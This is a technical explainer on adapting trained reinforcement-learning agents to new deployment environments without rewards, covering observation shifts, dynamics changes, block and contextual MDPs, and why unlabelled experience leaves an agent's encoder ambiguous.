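# Trained agents in unforeseen conditions without reward feedback: what can be assumed about the task staying the same

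## What is the problem, and why is there no reward to learn from?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by giving each step a score, called a reward, and adjusting the agent until its scores go up. Much of this training happens in simulators, where failed attempts do little harm, and the finished agent is then used somewhere else. The agent is trained in what is called the source environment and used in the deployment environment. The two are rarely alike, and rewards are usually unavailable in deployment. How can the agent still correct itself there, and what must be true of the new environment for the correction to work?

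In *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in simulation to bring the tip of a robot arm's gripper to a red disc on a table, then ran it on a physical UR-5 arm. The agent received only images from a camera in front of the table, and it could only move the gripper sideways or forward in small steps. On the real table, it pushed the gripper to one edge and kept pushing, no matter where the disc lay, and it succeeded in 15% of trials. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) had set a similar task on another arm with an uncalibrated camera, and in one version they shone disco lights on the scene while the arm worked.

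The task was the same as before. Touching the disc still counted as success, and the arm still went roughly where the agent sent it, though friction and dimensions differ slightly between any simulator and any real table. The agent could no longer work out the situation from the image. Nothing in the room computed a reward, so the failure did not show up as a drop in reward.

### The agent and its task in symbols

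The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, which for the arm means the positions of its joints and of the disc, and a set of actions A. The dynamics P take a state and an action to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further help from history. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy π, the rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected discounted return:

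J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the sum, so an arm that takes longer to reach the disc earns less than one that goes straight to it.

The agent receives an observation o, here a camera image, and never the state s itself. Yoneda and colleagues therefore add a set of observations O to the description, and they assume that a single observation holds enough information to pick a good action. An observation shift occurs when two environments have the same states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in the image that a given state produces.

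An agent that works from images has two jobs to do, and it helps to cut it in two accordingly. The encoder F turns an observation into a latent state z = F(o), a compact internal description of the situation. The policy head turns the latent state into probabilities over actions:

π(a | o) = π_z(a | F(o))

The encoder and the policy head are parts of one neural network, and the designer chooses where to divide them. Hansen and colleagues counted the first eight image-processing layers as the encoder for their robot arm. Training leaves in z whatever helped to earn reward in the source environment, and the designer doesn't specify that z must contain the disc's coordinates. Under new lighting, the same state s produces a different image and therefore a different z. The policy head responds to that z as it was trained to, perhaps with a firm movement towards the table edge. The head may need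 no changes, since it would work again if something could restore the old latent states.

### Where the reward went

The reward R is a function of the state, which a simulator holds in memory. The programmer can subtract the disc's position from the gripper's to get the distance between them, and use it to write a dense reward, one that scores every step of the approach and not only the arrival. On a real table, somebody has to measure where the gripper and the disc are. Hansen and colleagues say a dense reward is relatively easy to write for training but often impractical at deployment, where it can take substantial engineering. If the arm's own camera could measure that distance reliably under the new light, the perception problem would already be solved.

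The reward is almost impossible to measure in some tasks. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) gives the example of a robot digging lunar soil. The simulator can score the digging from the positions and velocities of millions of particles. On the Moon there is no external tracking system, and estimates of how much soil the robot moved and how much dust it threw up would be unreliable.

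Much of the difficulty goes away when a reward is available. *Reward as Observation* (2026) tested policies whose only inputs are rewards and actions. Changing the entire colour palette left their performance almost identical, because they take no image as input. But in the driving task, the reward came from the vehicle's position relative to recorded waypoints. The experimenters assume that a localisation system will supply that position in real use, and the arm at its table has no such system.

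A person can also watch the agent and score its attempts. In *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), a human labeller gave a robot arm +1 for each success as it continued training. Its success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75%. The run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the labeller had to judge at least 86 attempts for this one task.

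In 2026, the obvious solution is to use another model to provide the reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods, and some are good enough to learn from. In the monkey task, Lee and colleagues' own reward model brought the arm to 50%, and in a drawer-opening task to 80%, against 90% with the human labeller. An off-the-shelf model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, reached 10% and 45%. So the claim that there is no reward at deployment is less absolute than it was in 2020.

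Learned rewards have not solved the problem, though, because a learned reward usually depends on camera images too, and a change in lighting affects those images. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked a fixed visual success classifier while the scene around a robot changed. The classifier's agreement with human confirmations fell to about 46% in one task and 40% in another, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. The measure is rough because it counts unconfirmed successes as failures. A second classifier recovered, but it learned from new human confirmations. The same kind of change can make the policy fail too. In the same study, one robot-learning system's success rate at inserting a USB plug fell from 100% to zero as the lighting moved away from the training condition.

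Liang and colleagues tested 27 of these judges and found none that signalled when the camera view needed to settle the question was missing. Scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score identical robot videos under paraphrased instructions. GPT-5.1 gave the same video both a failing and a passing score in 15% of cases when only synonyms changed, and in 30% when the paraphrase turned an action into a goal or the reverse. Models trained specifically as robot reward models stayed under 12%. Newer general models may well do better, although among the models tested, neither size nor explicit reasoning reliably helped.

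Without a usable reward, ordinary fine-tuning stops, and the reason is plain arithmetic. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic Q(s, a), an estimate of the return still to come, towards the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and then shift the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. Take r away and the only remaining demand is that the estimates agree with one another. Q = 0 everywhere meets that demand. Shoving the gripper against the table edge then rates as highly as touching the disc.

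### Preparing for the change beforehand

One way round this is to do all the work while rewards are still available. Data augmentation alters the images that the agent trains on, such as by cropping or recolouring them. Domain randomisation alters the simulator itself, varying the textures, lighting and camera positions, and optionally the masses, frictions and delays. The difference matters for the arm because recolouring an image does not show how the table looks from further to the left. Yoneda and colleagues point out that robustness to camera position requires moving the camera in the renderer. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the aim of domain randomisation is for the real world to fall within the range covered in training.

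Randomised training often works. It raised the success of Hansen and colleagues' arm at reaching the disc over a patterned tablecloth from 48% to 80%. But on each of nine simulated control tasks, their agents trained on a hundred colour schemes scored lower in the original environment than agents trained without randomisation. Some of the losses were trivial, but a running cheetah figure's score dropped from 387 to 195. In a maze task, the randomised agent needed twice as many training episodes and still finished at −355, while the agent trained without randomisation reached 371. The designers also tried training on the full range of test colours, but training did not converge.

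Randomising the physics has a similar drawback. A policy that has to be safe for both a heavy robot and a light one tends to move cautiously on both. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats this trade-off between robustness and precision as basic to the method. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot's error in holding its commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on a narrow range of conditions, 0.20 after a moderate range and 0.27 after a wide one. Automatic domain randomisation, described in *Physical AI* (2026), widens each range as the agent masters the current one. The designer then has less tuning of ranges to do, but still has to choose which quantities to vary.

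Whether the training range covers the test conditions is a poor guide to success. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three standard algorithms at five widths of randomisation and tested them on simulated bodies whose masses and other properties were far from normal. Training on the two widest ranges, which included those bodies, did not consistently beat training on narrower ones. In a finger-spinning task, the narrowest randomised range did well even though the test bodies lay outside it. A wider range adds variety, but it also makes learning harder and gives the agent less practice in any one part of the range.

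None of this helps with a change that nobody thought of. Designers vary the factors on their list, but the deployment environment may differ in others. Hansen and colleagues tested agents trained with randomised colours by putting moving video behind the simulated figures. In five of eight tasks, these agents did worse than agents trained without randomisation, probably because random flat colours have little in common with the statistics of real video. Designers can add video to the list, but six factors with ten settings each already make a million combinations, and deployment may still change a seventh.

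### Adapting afterwards

The alternative is to wait until deployment and adapt the agent then. Once the arm stands at its table, it has only one camera position and one room to cope with, and every step it takes yields an observation, an action and the next observation, without extra data collection. Hansen et al. and Yoneda et al. both use such records to change the encoder after deployment. This approach is still in use. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) describes a method that corrects a robot policy in the middle of a task, using the unexecuted remainder of its previous action plan as the training target.

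There are three ways to use a trained agent in a new environment, and they differ in the information they may use. In zero-shot use, the agent runs unchanged and uses observations only to choose its next action. Fine-tuning with rewards may use observations, actions and rewards from the deployment environment, and may change the whole agent. Reward-free adaptation may use the observations and actions but not the rewards, and it commonly changes the encoder and leaves the policy head frozen. Hansen and colleagues compared all three on simulated figures with randomly changed colours. The scores are average returns, where a return is the sum of rewards over an episode. The experimenters recorded these rewards but withheld them from the zero-shot and reward-free agents.

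| Use of the agent | Walker, walking | Walker, standing | Cart-pole swing-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours, no adaptation | 911 | 966 | 849 |
| New colours, zero-shot | 406 | 743 | 585 |
| New colours, reward-free adaptation | 468 | 797 | 630 |
| New colours, fine-tuning on 1 rewarded episode | 395 | 661 | 538 |
| New colours, fine-tuning on 10 rewarded episodes | 489 | 728 | 605 |
| New colours, fine-tuning on 100 rewarded episodes | 561 | 784 | 650 |

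Fine-tuning on a single rewarded episode left the agent worse off than no adaptation, and it took a hundred such episodes to overtake the reward-free method on two of the three tasks. Scores often varied by 50 points or more between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The fine-tuning was also simple, and a specialist could improve on it. The gap between the first row and all the others is larger. Recolouring the figure cut the walking agent's score by more than half, and no method recovered even a third of the loss.

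The three categories concern what an agent receives from the deployment environment, but reward-free methods also differ in what they keep from training. Hansen and colleagues' agent keeps only its network weights. Yoneda and colleagues' agent keeps a store of latent states recorded in the source environment, and Orsula and colleagues' space robots keep a learned reward predictor, which stays frozen. A frozen predictor reflects how the task was scored in training and does not measure success anew, so it helps only as long as the old scoring still applies.

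Every reward-free method relies on an assumption about the task. It can make the new latent states resemble the old ones, or make them follow one another as the old ones did, but it has no independent check on whether the resulting behaviour is good. Yoneda and colleagues explicitly assume that the task the agent learned in training is still well defined in the new environment and is still the one it should perform.

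## What is assumed when the task is said to stay the same?

Yoneda and colleagues assume that the trained task is still well defined. They conclude directly from this that, "without further assumptions or loss of generality", the problem is to adapt a policy between two Markov decision processes that share dynamics and rewards and differ only in their images.

That wording comes from the 2022 revision of their paper, and Yoneda's doctoral thesis, *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024), repeats the sentence unchanged. Both texts use a weaker and a stronger version of the premise. In the introduction, the task only has to remain well defined, but by the start of the method, the premise is that "the task, and the underlying MDP has not changed". A Markov decision process (MDP) includes the dynamics, so the stronger premise already assumes what the argument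 was supposed to establish.

A task can remain as well defined as before, with the same reward function, even when the dynamics change. A planetary rover with a locked wheel must still cross the terrain, and an engineer could still score the crossing by distance gained, but the command that used to send the rover straight ahead now turns it aside. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) studies this kind of change, using two decision processes that share states, actions and rewards and differ only in dynamics.

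A task can stay the same while its reward function changes. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) treats a task as a label for a kind of behaviour, such as "walking". Two humanoids with different bodies can share that label but need different reward functions to produce walking.

We can rescue the claim of generality by adding to the state a variable c that records whether the wheel is locked. Both environments then trivially share a single set of dynamics. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) point out in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* that such a merged process splits into chains with no transitions between them, because c never changes during an episode. The damaged rover therefore visits only states that it never visited in training, so it has no old latent states to restore. Forcing its latent states to resemble those from training would erase the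 one fact that the policy head needs, which is that the wheel is locked.

Assuming shared dynamics is a sensible way to define a problem. *Reward as Observation* fixes the dynamics to isolate the observation shift. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, also assume shared states, dynamics and rewards. The assumption of shared dynamics held exactly in the simulated tests of Yoneda and colleagues, where only backgrounds, colours and camera positions changed, but only roughly for their physical arm. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), moving from simulation to reality generally changes the dynamics and the distribution of states as well as the observations, but probably not the reward.

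### Seven assumptions in place of one

"The task stays the same" covers at least seven claims, and any of them can fail while others hold. In the table, the emission function q(o | s) is the probability that state s produces observation o. Unprimed symbols refer to the source environment and primed symbols to deployment, except s′, which is always the next state.

| Assumption | Exact statement | Holds | Fails |
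|---|---|---|---|
| The task is well defined | Some reward function R′ on deployment states and actions expresses what the designer wants | The room is darker, but the disc is on the table | There is no disc |
| Same reward on states | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) for all s and a | Touching the disc still counts as success | The operator now wants the gripper kept off the disc |
| Same dynamics | P′(s′ \| s, a) = P(s′ \| s, a) for all s, a and s′ | Someone has repainted the table | A wheel has locked |
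| Same meaning of actions | If P′(s′ \| s, a) = P(s′ \| s, g(a)), then g(a) = a | The motors have their old wiring | Left and right are reversed, so g(a) = −a |
| Observations carry enough information | A decoder f′ exists with f′(o) = s whenever q′(o \| s) > 0 | The camera has moved but still shows gripper and disc | The gripper hides the disc |
| The data visit comparable states | d′(s, a) ≈ d(s, a), where d is how often each pair occurs in the recorded data | Small random movements on similar tables | The disc lay anywhere in training and now always lies on the right |
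| The policy pursues the intended task | Given the old latent states, the policy head comes close to the highest possible J′ | The agent learned to reach the disc | The disc was always on the right, and the agent learned to go right |

If the assumptions about reward, dynamics, actions and observations all hold, good behaviour carries over. If a new encoder maps every state to the latent state it had in training, the policy head chooses actions in each state with the same probabilities as before. Because the dynamics and reward function are also unchanged, those actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and the rewards are the same. This holds at every step, so the expected return from a given starting state is the same as in training, whatever the images look like. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reaches the matching result for optimal policies, which stay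 the same if only the observation function changes. Its example is Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a new colour doesn't change the best action.

The proof does not establish whether the old behaviour was good. An agent that learned to move to the right will competently do so again once it sees clearly, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

The table is too strict in one respect, because the dynamics need not match everywhere. Kim and colleagues define when a mapping of states and actions can transfer a policy between two deterministic decision processes, and their condition compares dynamics only where an optimal policy goes. A patch of oil in a corner that the arm never visits therefore does not matter. A changed viewpoint is an easy case under their definition because the states still match one to one.

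Small mismatches can still add up over time. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's value in a decision process and its value in an approximate model of that process:

value difference ≤ (ε_R + γ L ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step, ε_P is the largest error in the predicted next state, and L is the limit on how steeply the value changes from state to state. We can treat the source environment as the approximate model and deployment as the real process. With γ = 0.99, the denominator is 0.01, so a reward error of 0.01 per step can grow into a value error of 1. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

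#### Reversed controls

A change in what actions do is technically a change in dynamics, but it has its own row because the commands can be relabelled while the physics stays the same. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare it to borrowing a colleague's laptop on which the trackpad scrolls the other way. Trying harder does not help, and neither does averaging the two habits. They call such settings non-overlapping, meaning that any policy without memory or knowledge of the setting must do noticeably worse in at least one of them than is possible there. Their agent infers the setting from its recent transitions, and it outscored domain randomisation by 58.1% on held-out settings.

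Reversed controls are a particular problem for an agent that is also trying to repair its perception. Suppose a cart moves along a line by the rule s′ = s + a, and its task is to reach +1. In deployment the images are new and the motor is also wired backwards, so that s′ = s − a. An adaptation method looks for an encoder whose latent states follow the old rule, z′ = z + a. The correct encoding, z = s, breaks this rule because it gives z′ = z − a. The mirrored encoding, z = −s, follows it, because z′ = −s′ = −s + a = z + a. The policy head then brings z to +1, which leaves the cart at −1, the wrong end of the line, even though every latent transition follows the old rule.

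#### Enough information, and comparable data

Most tasks don't require a decoder that recovers the whole state. Huang and colleagues show that a policy can ignore any part of the state that never influences the reward, now or later. Zhang and colleagues note that in Cartpole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the return, which includes later rewards, also requires their velocities. A single image shows no velocity, so an agent that works from images needs several consecutive frames to recover the relevant part of the state.

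The comparable-states assumption concerns the recorded data more than the environment. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly rely on a way of acting that visits similar states in training and deployment, and that it should also reach the states with high rewards. To their surprise, random actions did well enough. Such actions would not do well enough if the disc was on the left and right equally often in training but always on the right in deployment. An encoder that reproduced the old mix of latent states would then have to represent half of the right-hand discs as left-hand ones, even if nothing were wrong with the reward, dynamics or camera.

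### Block decision processes: each observation has one state

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced a formalism that makes the information requirement exact. A block Markov decision process has a finite set of states that the agent never sees and a possibly infinite set of observations, each of which can come from only one state. (Their "latent state" is s, not the agent's z.) The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and a perfect decoder f* maps each observation to its state. If the gripper is at rest and the disc can lie in nine places, there are nine blocks, each of which may contain millions of images.

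The rule for passing from one image to the next then splits in two:

P(o′ | o, a) = q(o′ | f*(o′)) · p(f*(o′) | f*(o), a)

The factor p determines how the hidden state changes, and q determines the image produced from the new state. A pure observation shift changes q but not p. A good decoder helps greatly because it reduces the problem to a table with one row per state, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of states rather than the number of images.

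Du and colleagues concede that the block condition looks severe, but argue that it is necessary for efficient learning when the reward may depend on the state in any way. Their main definition leaves out rewards because the paper is about exploring every state, so the block structure alone is not enough to determine whether the task has stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues add rewards and extend the definition to a family of environments. All members share the states, the dynamics and the reward function, but each environment e has its own emission function q_e. If two environments can produce the same observation, it must come from the same state in both. Flipping the camera image from left to right breaks this condition on a symmetrical table, because a disc on the left now produces the picture that a disc on the right used to produce. No fixed encoder can be correct for both cameras,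 but one adapted to the flipped camera can be correct for that camera, because each picture still comes from a single state within that environment. This is an advantage of adapting after deployment over training one encoder to handle every environment.

The same paper uses bisimilarity to define precisely when a change is irrelevant. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar for a robot that washes dishes but not for one that hangs wallpaper, so whether a change is an observation shift depends on the task as well as the camera. The background can also move by its own rules, as disco lights do, as long as it doesn't affect the expected reward.

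This guarantees that a correct encoder exists, but not that the agent can find it. Zhang and colleagues remark that the problem can be made arbitrarily difficult if the images from different environments have nothing in common. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) says that generalisation to new environments may be impossible without some assumption about how their emission functions are related.

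### Contextual decision processes: a hidden setting

A block family varies only the images, but in the contextual Markov decision process of Hallak and colleagues, a context c, fixed for the length of an episode, determines the dynamics, the rewards and the distribution of starting states. Their example is a website whose visitors respond differently depending on their age or location, which are unobserved. To simplify the analysis, however, they then keep the rewards the same across contexts.

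Later versions let the context change the observations too. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the context determines everything except the set of available actions. For a self-driving car, the weather and time of day alter the images, the road surface alters the dynamics, and the destination alters the reward. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) sorts research fields by which of these changes. The reward changes when an agent learns to reach many goals, and the dynamics, images or both change when it moves from simulation to reality.

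Whether a quantity is context or state depends on how long it stays fixed. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) gives the example of a wheeled robot carrying a load over changing ground. The mass of the load is context because it stays constant for the episode, while the friction of the ground is part of the state because it changes as the robot drives. The torque on the wheels is the action, and the robot observes its velocity.

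Huang and colleagues give each kind of change its own parameter. With some detail left out, their model is:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θˢ, noise)

oₜ = g(sₜ, θᵒ, noise)

rₜ = h(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θʳ, noise)

Under the same-task assumption, θˢ and θʳ keep their training values while θᵒ may change. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) instead holds the reward fixed and lets a hidden context, such as gravity or friction, change the dynamics.

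The equations also show that no reward-free method can detect a change in θʳ alone from observations and actions alone. The parameter θʳ appears only in the last line, and the reward affects neither the next state nor the next observation, so a given policy produces observations and actions with the same probabilities as before. If the operator now wants the gripper kept off the disc, nothing in the camera images reveals this, and the agent has to learn of it by some other route. A change in θˢ does affect what the agent observes over time, although the backwards motor shows how an adaptable encoder can mask the evidence.

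Some papers classify the same kind of change differently. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes slippery ground and extra weight on a legged robot as changes in its observations. The paper's decision process has no hidden state and transitions directly from one sensor reading to the next, so any physical change changes the sequence of readings. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a weight on the robot's calf would be a change in θˢ. A method advertised for "observation changes" may therefore assume much less or much more about the dynamics than the name suggests.

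### Where the agent gets its definition of the task

When no reward arrives, the approach of Yoneda and colleagues relies on the frozen policy head to determine what the agent should do. The head contains no separate description of success, so restoring the old latent states restores the old behaviour, whether it was good or bad. This is a weakness once the dynamics change. The rover with the locked wheel needs new commands to reach an old goal, and a policy head cannot rank commands that it would not have chosen.

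A learned reward predictor can score behaviour without reward feedback. The agent of Röder and colleagues builds on DreamerV3, which learns a world model that predicts rewards and latent states, and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. If the predictor stays fixed, as in the space robots of Orsula and colleagues, the policy can change while the scoring stays the same. For this to work, the reward function must be unchanged and the latent states must still mean what they meant in training. If the encoder places the gripper on the disc when it is ten centimetres away, the predicted reward will be high even though the gripper has missed.

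Alfarra and colleagues use a frozen critic instead. They adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimated return, Q(o, π(o)), averaged over stored observations. This looks much like using a reward predictor, but a critic contains more. For a fixed policy, the true values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

and the average runs over the next states s′ that the source dynamics produce. The critic has therefore absorbed the old dynamics together with the old reward. After someone straps a weight to the robot's leg, its estimates still describe a robot without one. Alfarra and colleagues accept that the change affects the critic, and warn that simply maximising its output can exploit overconfident estimates. They nevertheless found the signal useful, with improvements of up to 80% on simulated legged robots. An outdated definition of the task can evidently still point in roughly the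 right direction.

A goal image works differently, because a person can replace it without retraining the agent. The agent receives a picture of the desired result, encodes both the picture and its current observation, and acts to bring its current latent state F(o) close to that of the picture, F(o_g). If the picture dates from training and the room has new lighting, the two latent states may differ even when the gripper is in the right place. A photograph taken under the new lighting avoids this, but someone has to produce the desired result there first. A picture also makes unintended details part of the goal, such as where the shadows fall.

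A written instruction can stay the same across applications while what it requires changes. The agent in *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) operates graphical applications that it did not see in its initial training, and its behaviour depends on a task that it receives as input. In the contextual formalism, the instruction is a part of the context that the agent can observe. If the instruction is "Archive the invoice", clicking "Archive" might move the file to a folder in one application and start a thirty-day countdown to deletion in another. The instruction is equally clear in both, but the same click should be rewarded differently. The agent does not have to work this out from the wording alone, because it receives rewards on a set of practice tasks in the new application before it is evaluated on others.

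## Can unlabelled experience show what the new observations mean?

Suppose the rewards, dynamics and actions stay the same and only the images are new. The correct encoder maps each new image to the latent state that the same underlying state had in training. To find this encoder, the agent can use its record of new images and the actions it took between them, along with whatever it kept from training. Several encoders often fit this data equally well, and perhaps only one of them lets the agent reach its goal. More experience of the same kind does not help, because the wrong encoders would fit any amount of it.

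### Six cells in a ring

In a simple example, an agent moves around a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Moving right takes it to the next higher number and moving left to the next lower one, and cell 5 connects back to cell 0. The reward is in cell 0. During training, each cell had its own colour. The agent learned to map each colour to its cell number, which serves as the latent state, and then to take the shorter route to cell 0 and stop. In deployment, animal pictures cover the colours: an owl in cell 0, then a fox, a crab, a swan, a goat and a frog. An encoder is now a list that gives each animal a number, and the correct list runs from owl = 0 to frog = 5.

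In both environments, the agent gathers data by starting in a random cell and moving left or right at random, so it spends a sixth of its time in each cell. The simplest way to choose an encoder is to require that each latent state occur as often as it did in training. Each number must then come up a sixth of the time, so each animal must have a different number. This doesn't determine which animal gets which number, so 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 lists meet the requirement.

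The order of the pictures narrows down the possible lists. If the encoder must also reproduce how often each number follows each other number, neighbouring cells must stay neighbours. Only twelve lists meet this condition, namely the six rotations of the correct list and their mirror images. Taking the actions into account removes the mirror images and leaves the six rotations, because a move to the right has to raise the number by one. The agent can still give the owl any of the six numbers, and that choice determines the other five.

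In the list that is off by two, owl = 2, fox = 3, crab = 4, swan = 5, goat = 0 and frog = 1. When the agent stands on the swan, its latent state is 5, and the world model from training predicts that a move to the right leads to 0. The agent moves right and sees the goat, which the encoder maps to 0, as predicted. The prediction error is zero in every cell and for both actions, because e(s) = s + 2 (counting round the ring) gives e(s ± 1) = e(s) ± 1. Under the frozen policy head, the agent then walks to the cell with latent state 0 and stops on the goat, two cells away from the reward.

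Watching the policy would not reveal the mistake, because its latent states approach 0 by the shortest path and stay there, as in training. A frozen reward predictor would not reveal it either, because it would predict a reward on the goat.

An anchor, one known match between a picture and a training state, settles the matter if the encoder already has to respect the actions:

| What the encoder must reproduce | Lists that fit | Lists that fit given one anchor |
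|---|---|---|
| How often each latent state occurs | 720 | 120 |
| How often each latent state follows another | 12 | 2 |
| The same, for each action separately | 6 | 1 |

The second row shows that a correct anchor may not be enough. If the agent knows only that owl = 0 and ignores its actions, a mirrored list remains possible, with the fox and frog swapped and the crab and goat swapped. With this list, the policy head moves right from the fox, away from the owl, and ends up going back and forth around the swan, on the opposite side of the ring from the reward.

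#### What can break the tie

The six rotations fit equally well because the ring looks the same from every cell. But if there were a wall between cells 5 and 0, the frog would be the only picture from which moving right leads nowhere, so it would have to be cell 5.

The starting cell can also show which picture belongs to which cell. If every episode begins in cell 3, in both training and deployment, and the first picture is always the swan, then the swan stands for cell 3. The starting cell may also vary, as long as no rotation of the ring leaves the starting distribution unchanged. If half the episodes start in cell 1 and half in cell 4, two lists remain possible, because turning the ring by three cells swaps those two cells.

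But this kind of evidence is reliable only if the starts have not changed. Suppose someone now puts the agent in cell 5 each time. The same reasoning gives frog = 3, every later prediction still comes true, and the agent walks to the crab.

Slight unevenness in how often the agent visits each cell is hard to use in practice. If the agent visits one cell 17% of the time and another 16%, it needs about 13,000 independent visits before the difference reaches two standard errors. Successive steps of a walk are not independent, so the actual number would be higher.

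### Relabellings that leave a distribution unchanged

Mathematicians call the 720 reshufflings measure-preserving automorphisms. Such an automorphism is a one-to-one relabelling m of the possible values that leaves all probabilities unchanged, so if x has distribution p, m(x) does too. One example is any rotation of a round, bell-shaped cloud of points about its centre. If an encoder F produces latent states with the right distribution, then so does F followed by m. A method that checks only the distribution therefore cannot distinguish between the two.

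Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, studied this problem in CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. It trains one network for each direction, requiring that translated images be distributed like real ones and that an image translated there and back return unchanged. A relabelling that preserves the distribution (an automorphism) can meet both requirements, because the return translation can undo it. Moriakov and colleagues proved that every automorphism turns one perfect solution into another, and that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism, so there are exactly as many perfect solutions as automorphisms, if there are any. Their networks also learned such relabellings in practice, even when the task was to translate a collection of images into itself.

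A finite set of states has an automorphism whenever two states occur equally often, because they can swap places. If the agent visited all six cells of the ring at different rates, the frequencies alone would determine the list. A continuous quantity always has an automorphism. For example, if the gripper's position along the table edge has a continuous distribution, however lopsided, exchanging each position with the one of opposite rank leaves the distribution unchanged. The leftmost tenth of positions then changes places with the rightmost tenth.

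Penalising the translation for changing its input is a partial remedy. Moriakov and colleagues find that this penalty helps less as the two collections grow more different, because its weight must then be small for the translation to work at all. An agent that starts adapting from its trained encoder probably has a similar bias towards small changes, which is useful when the room has become a little darker but not when animals have replaced colours.

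#### The gripper and the disc

An agent's experience will fail to reveal a harmful relabelling only if the relabelling preserves the dynamics as well as the frequencies of observations. In a deterministic environment, preserving the dynamics means that relabelling a state and then acting leads to the same state as acting and then relabelling: P(m(s), a) = m(P(s, a)).

For the robot arm that reaches for a disc, this rules out mirrored or stretched encodings of the gripper's position, because a command to move five centimetres to the right must shift the latent position five centimetres to the right. The ends of the gripper's range determine the remaining offset, so the arm can work out which images show its gripper on the left.

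Unlike the gripper, the disc lies still. An encoder could read the gripper's position correctly but swap left and right for the disc. No transition would contradict it, since a disc that does not move is equally easy to predict on either side. If discs were equally common on both sides in training and deployment, the frequencies of disc positions would not reveal the error either. The policy head would then steer the gripper to the wrong side. The error could show up when the gripper touches or covers the disc, but only if the training data and the latent state capture such events.

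Comparing distances instead of positions leads to much the same result. Relational matching looks for a correspondence that preserves the distances within each environment. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is useful when two agents have different sensors or bodies and their observations can't be meaningfully compared directly. On the ring, twelve lists preserve the distances, counted in steps.

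*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) applies the idea to control. An agent learns from a single expert demonstration by reproducing the pattern of distances within it. The method recovers the best policy only up to isometries, which are relabellings that preserve distances. The paper's practical solution is to repeat training with different random seeds until a run produces the right policy, which requires someone to recognise that run.

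### What optimal behaviour adds

Kim and colleagues have a theory of when matching does identify a usable correspondence. It concerns two deterministic decision processes, x (where the agent must act) and y (where a good policy exists). A reduction from x to y consists of a map φ from states to states and a map ψ from actions to actions. It has to meet these conditions:

- If φ(s) and ψ(a) form an optimal pair in y, meaning a state and action that some optimal policy visits, then s and a form an optimal pair in x.
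- Every state and action in an optimal pair of y has at least one counterpart in x.
- On those counterparts, acting and then translating gives the same state as translating and then acting.

Two processes are alignable if there is a reduction from either one to the other. For instance, the states of a human arm can merge into those of a robot arm with fewer joints if the task does not need the extra joints.

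Their first theorem states that a reduction gives the agent an optimal policy in x. The agent translates its state into y with φ, looks up the optimal action there, and translates that action back. The second theorem concerns how to find a reduction. If the processes are alignable, some maps meet two objectives: the translated policy is optimal in x, and its translated transitions occur as often as those of an optimal policy in y. Conversely, any state map and one-to-one action map that meet both objectives form a reduction. The optimal policy in y must be a covering one, which takes every optimal action with nonzero probability.

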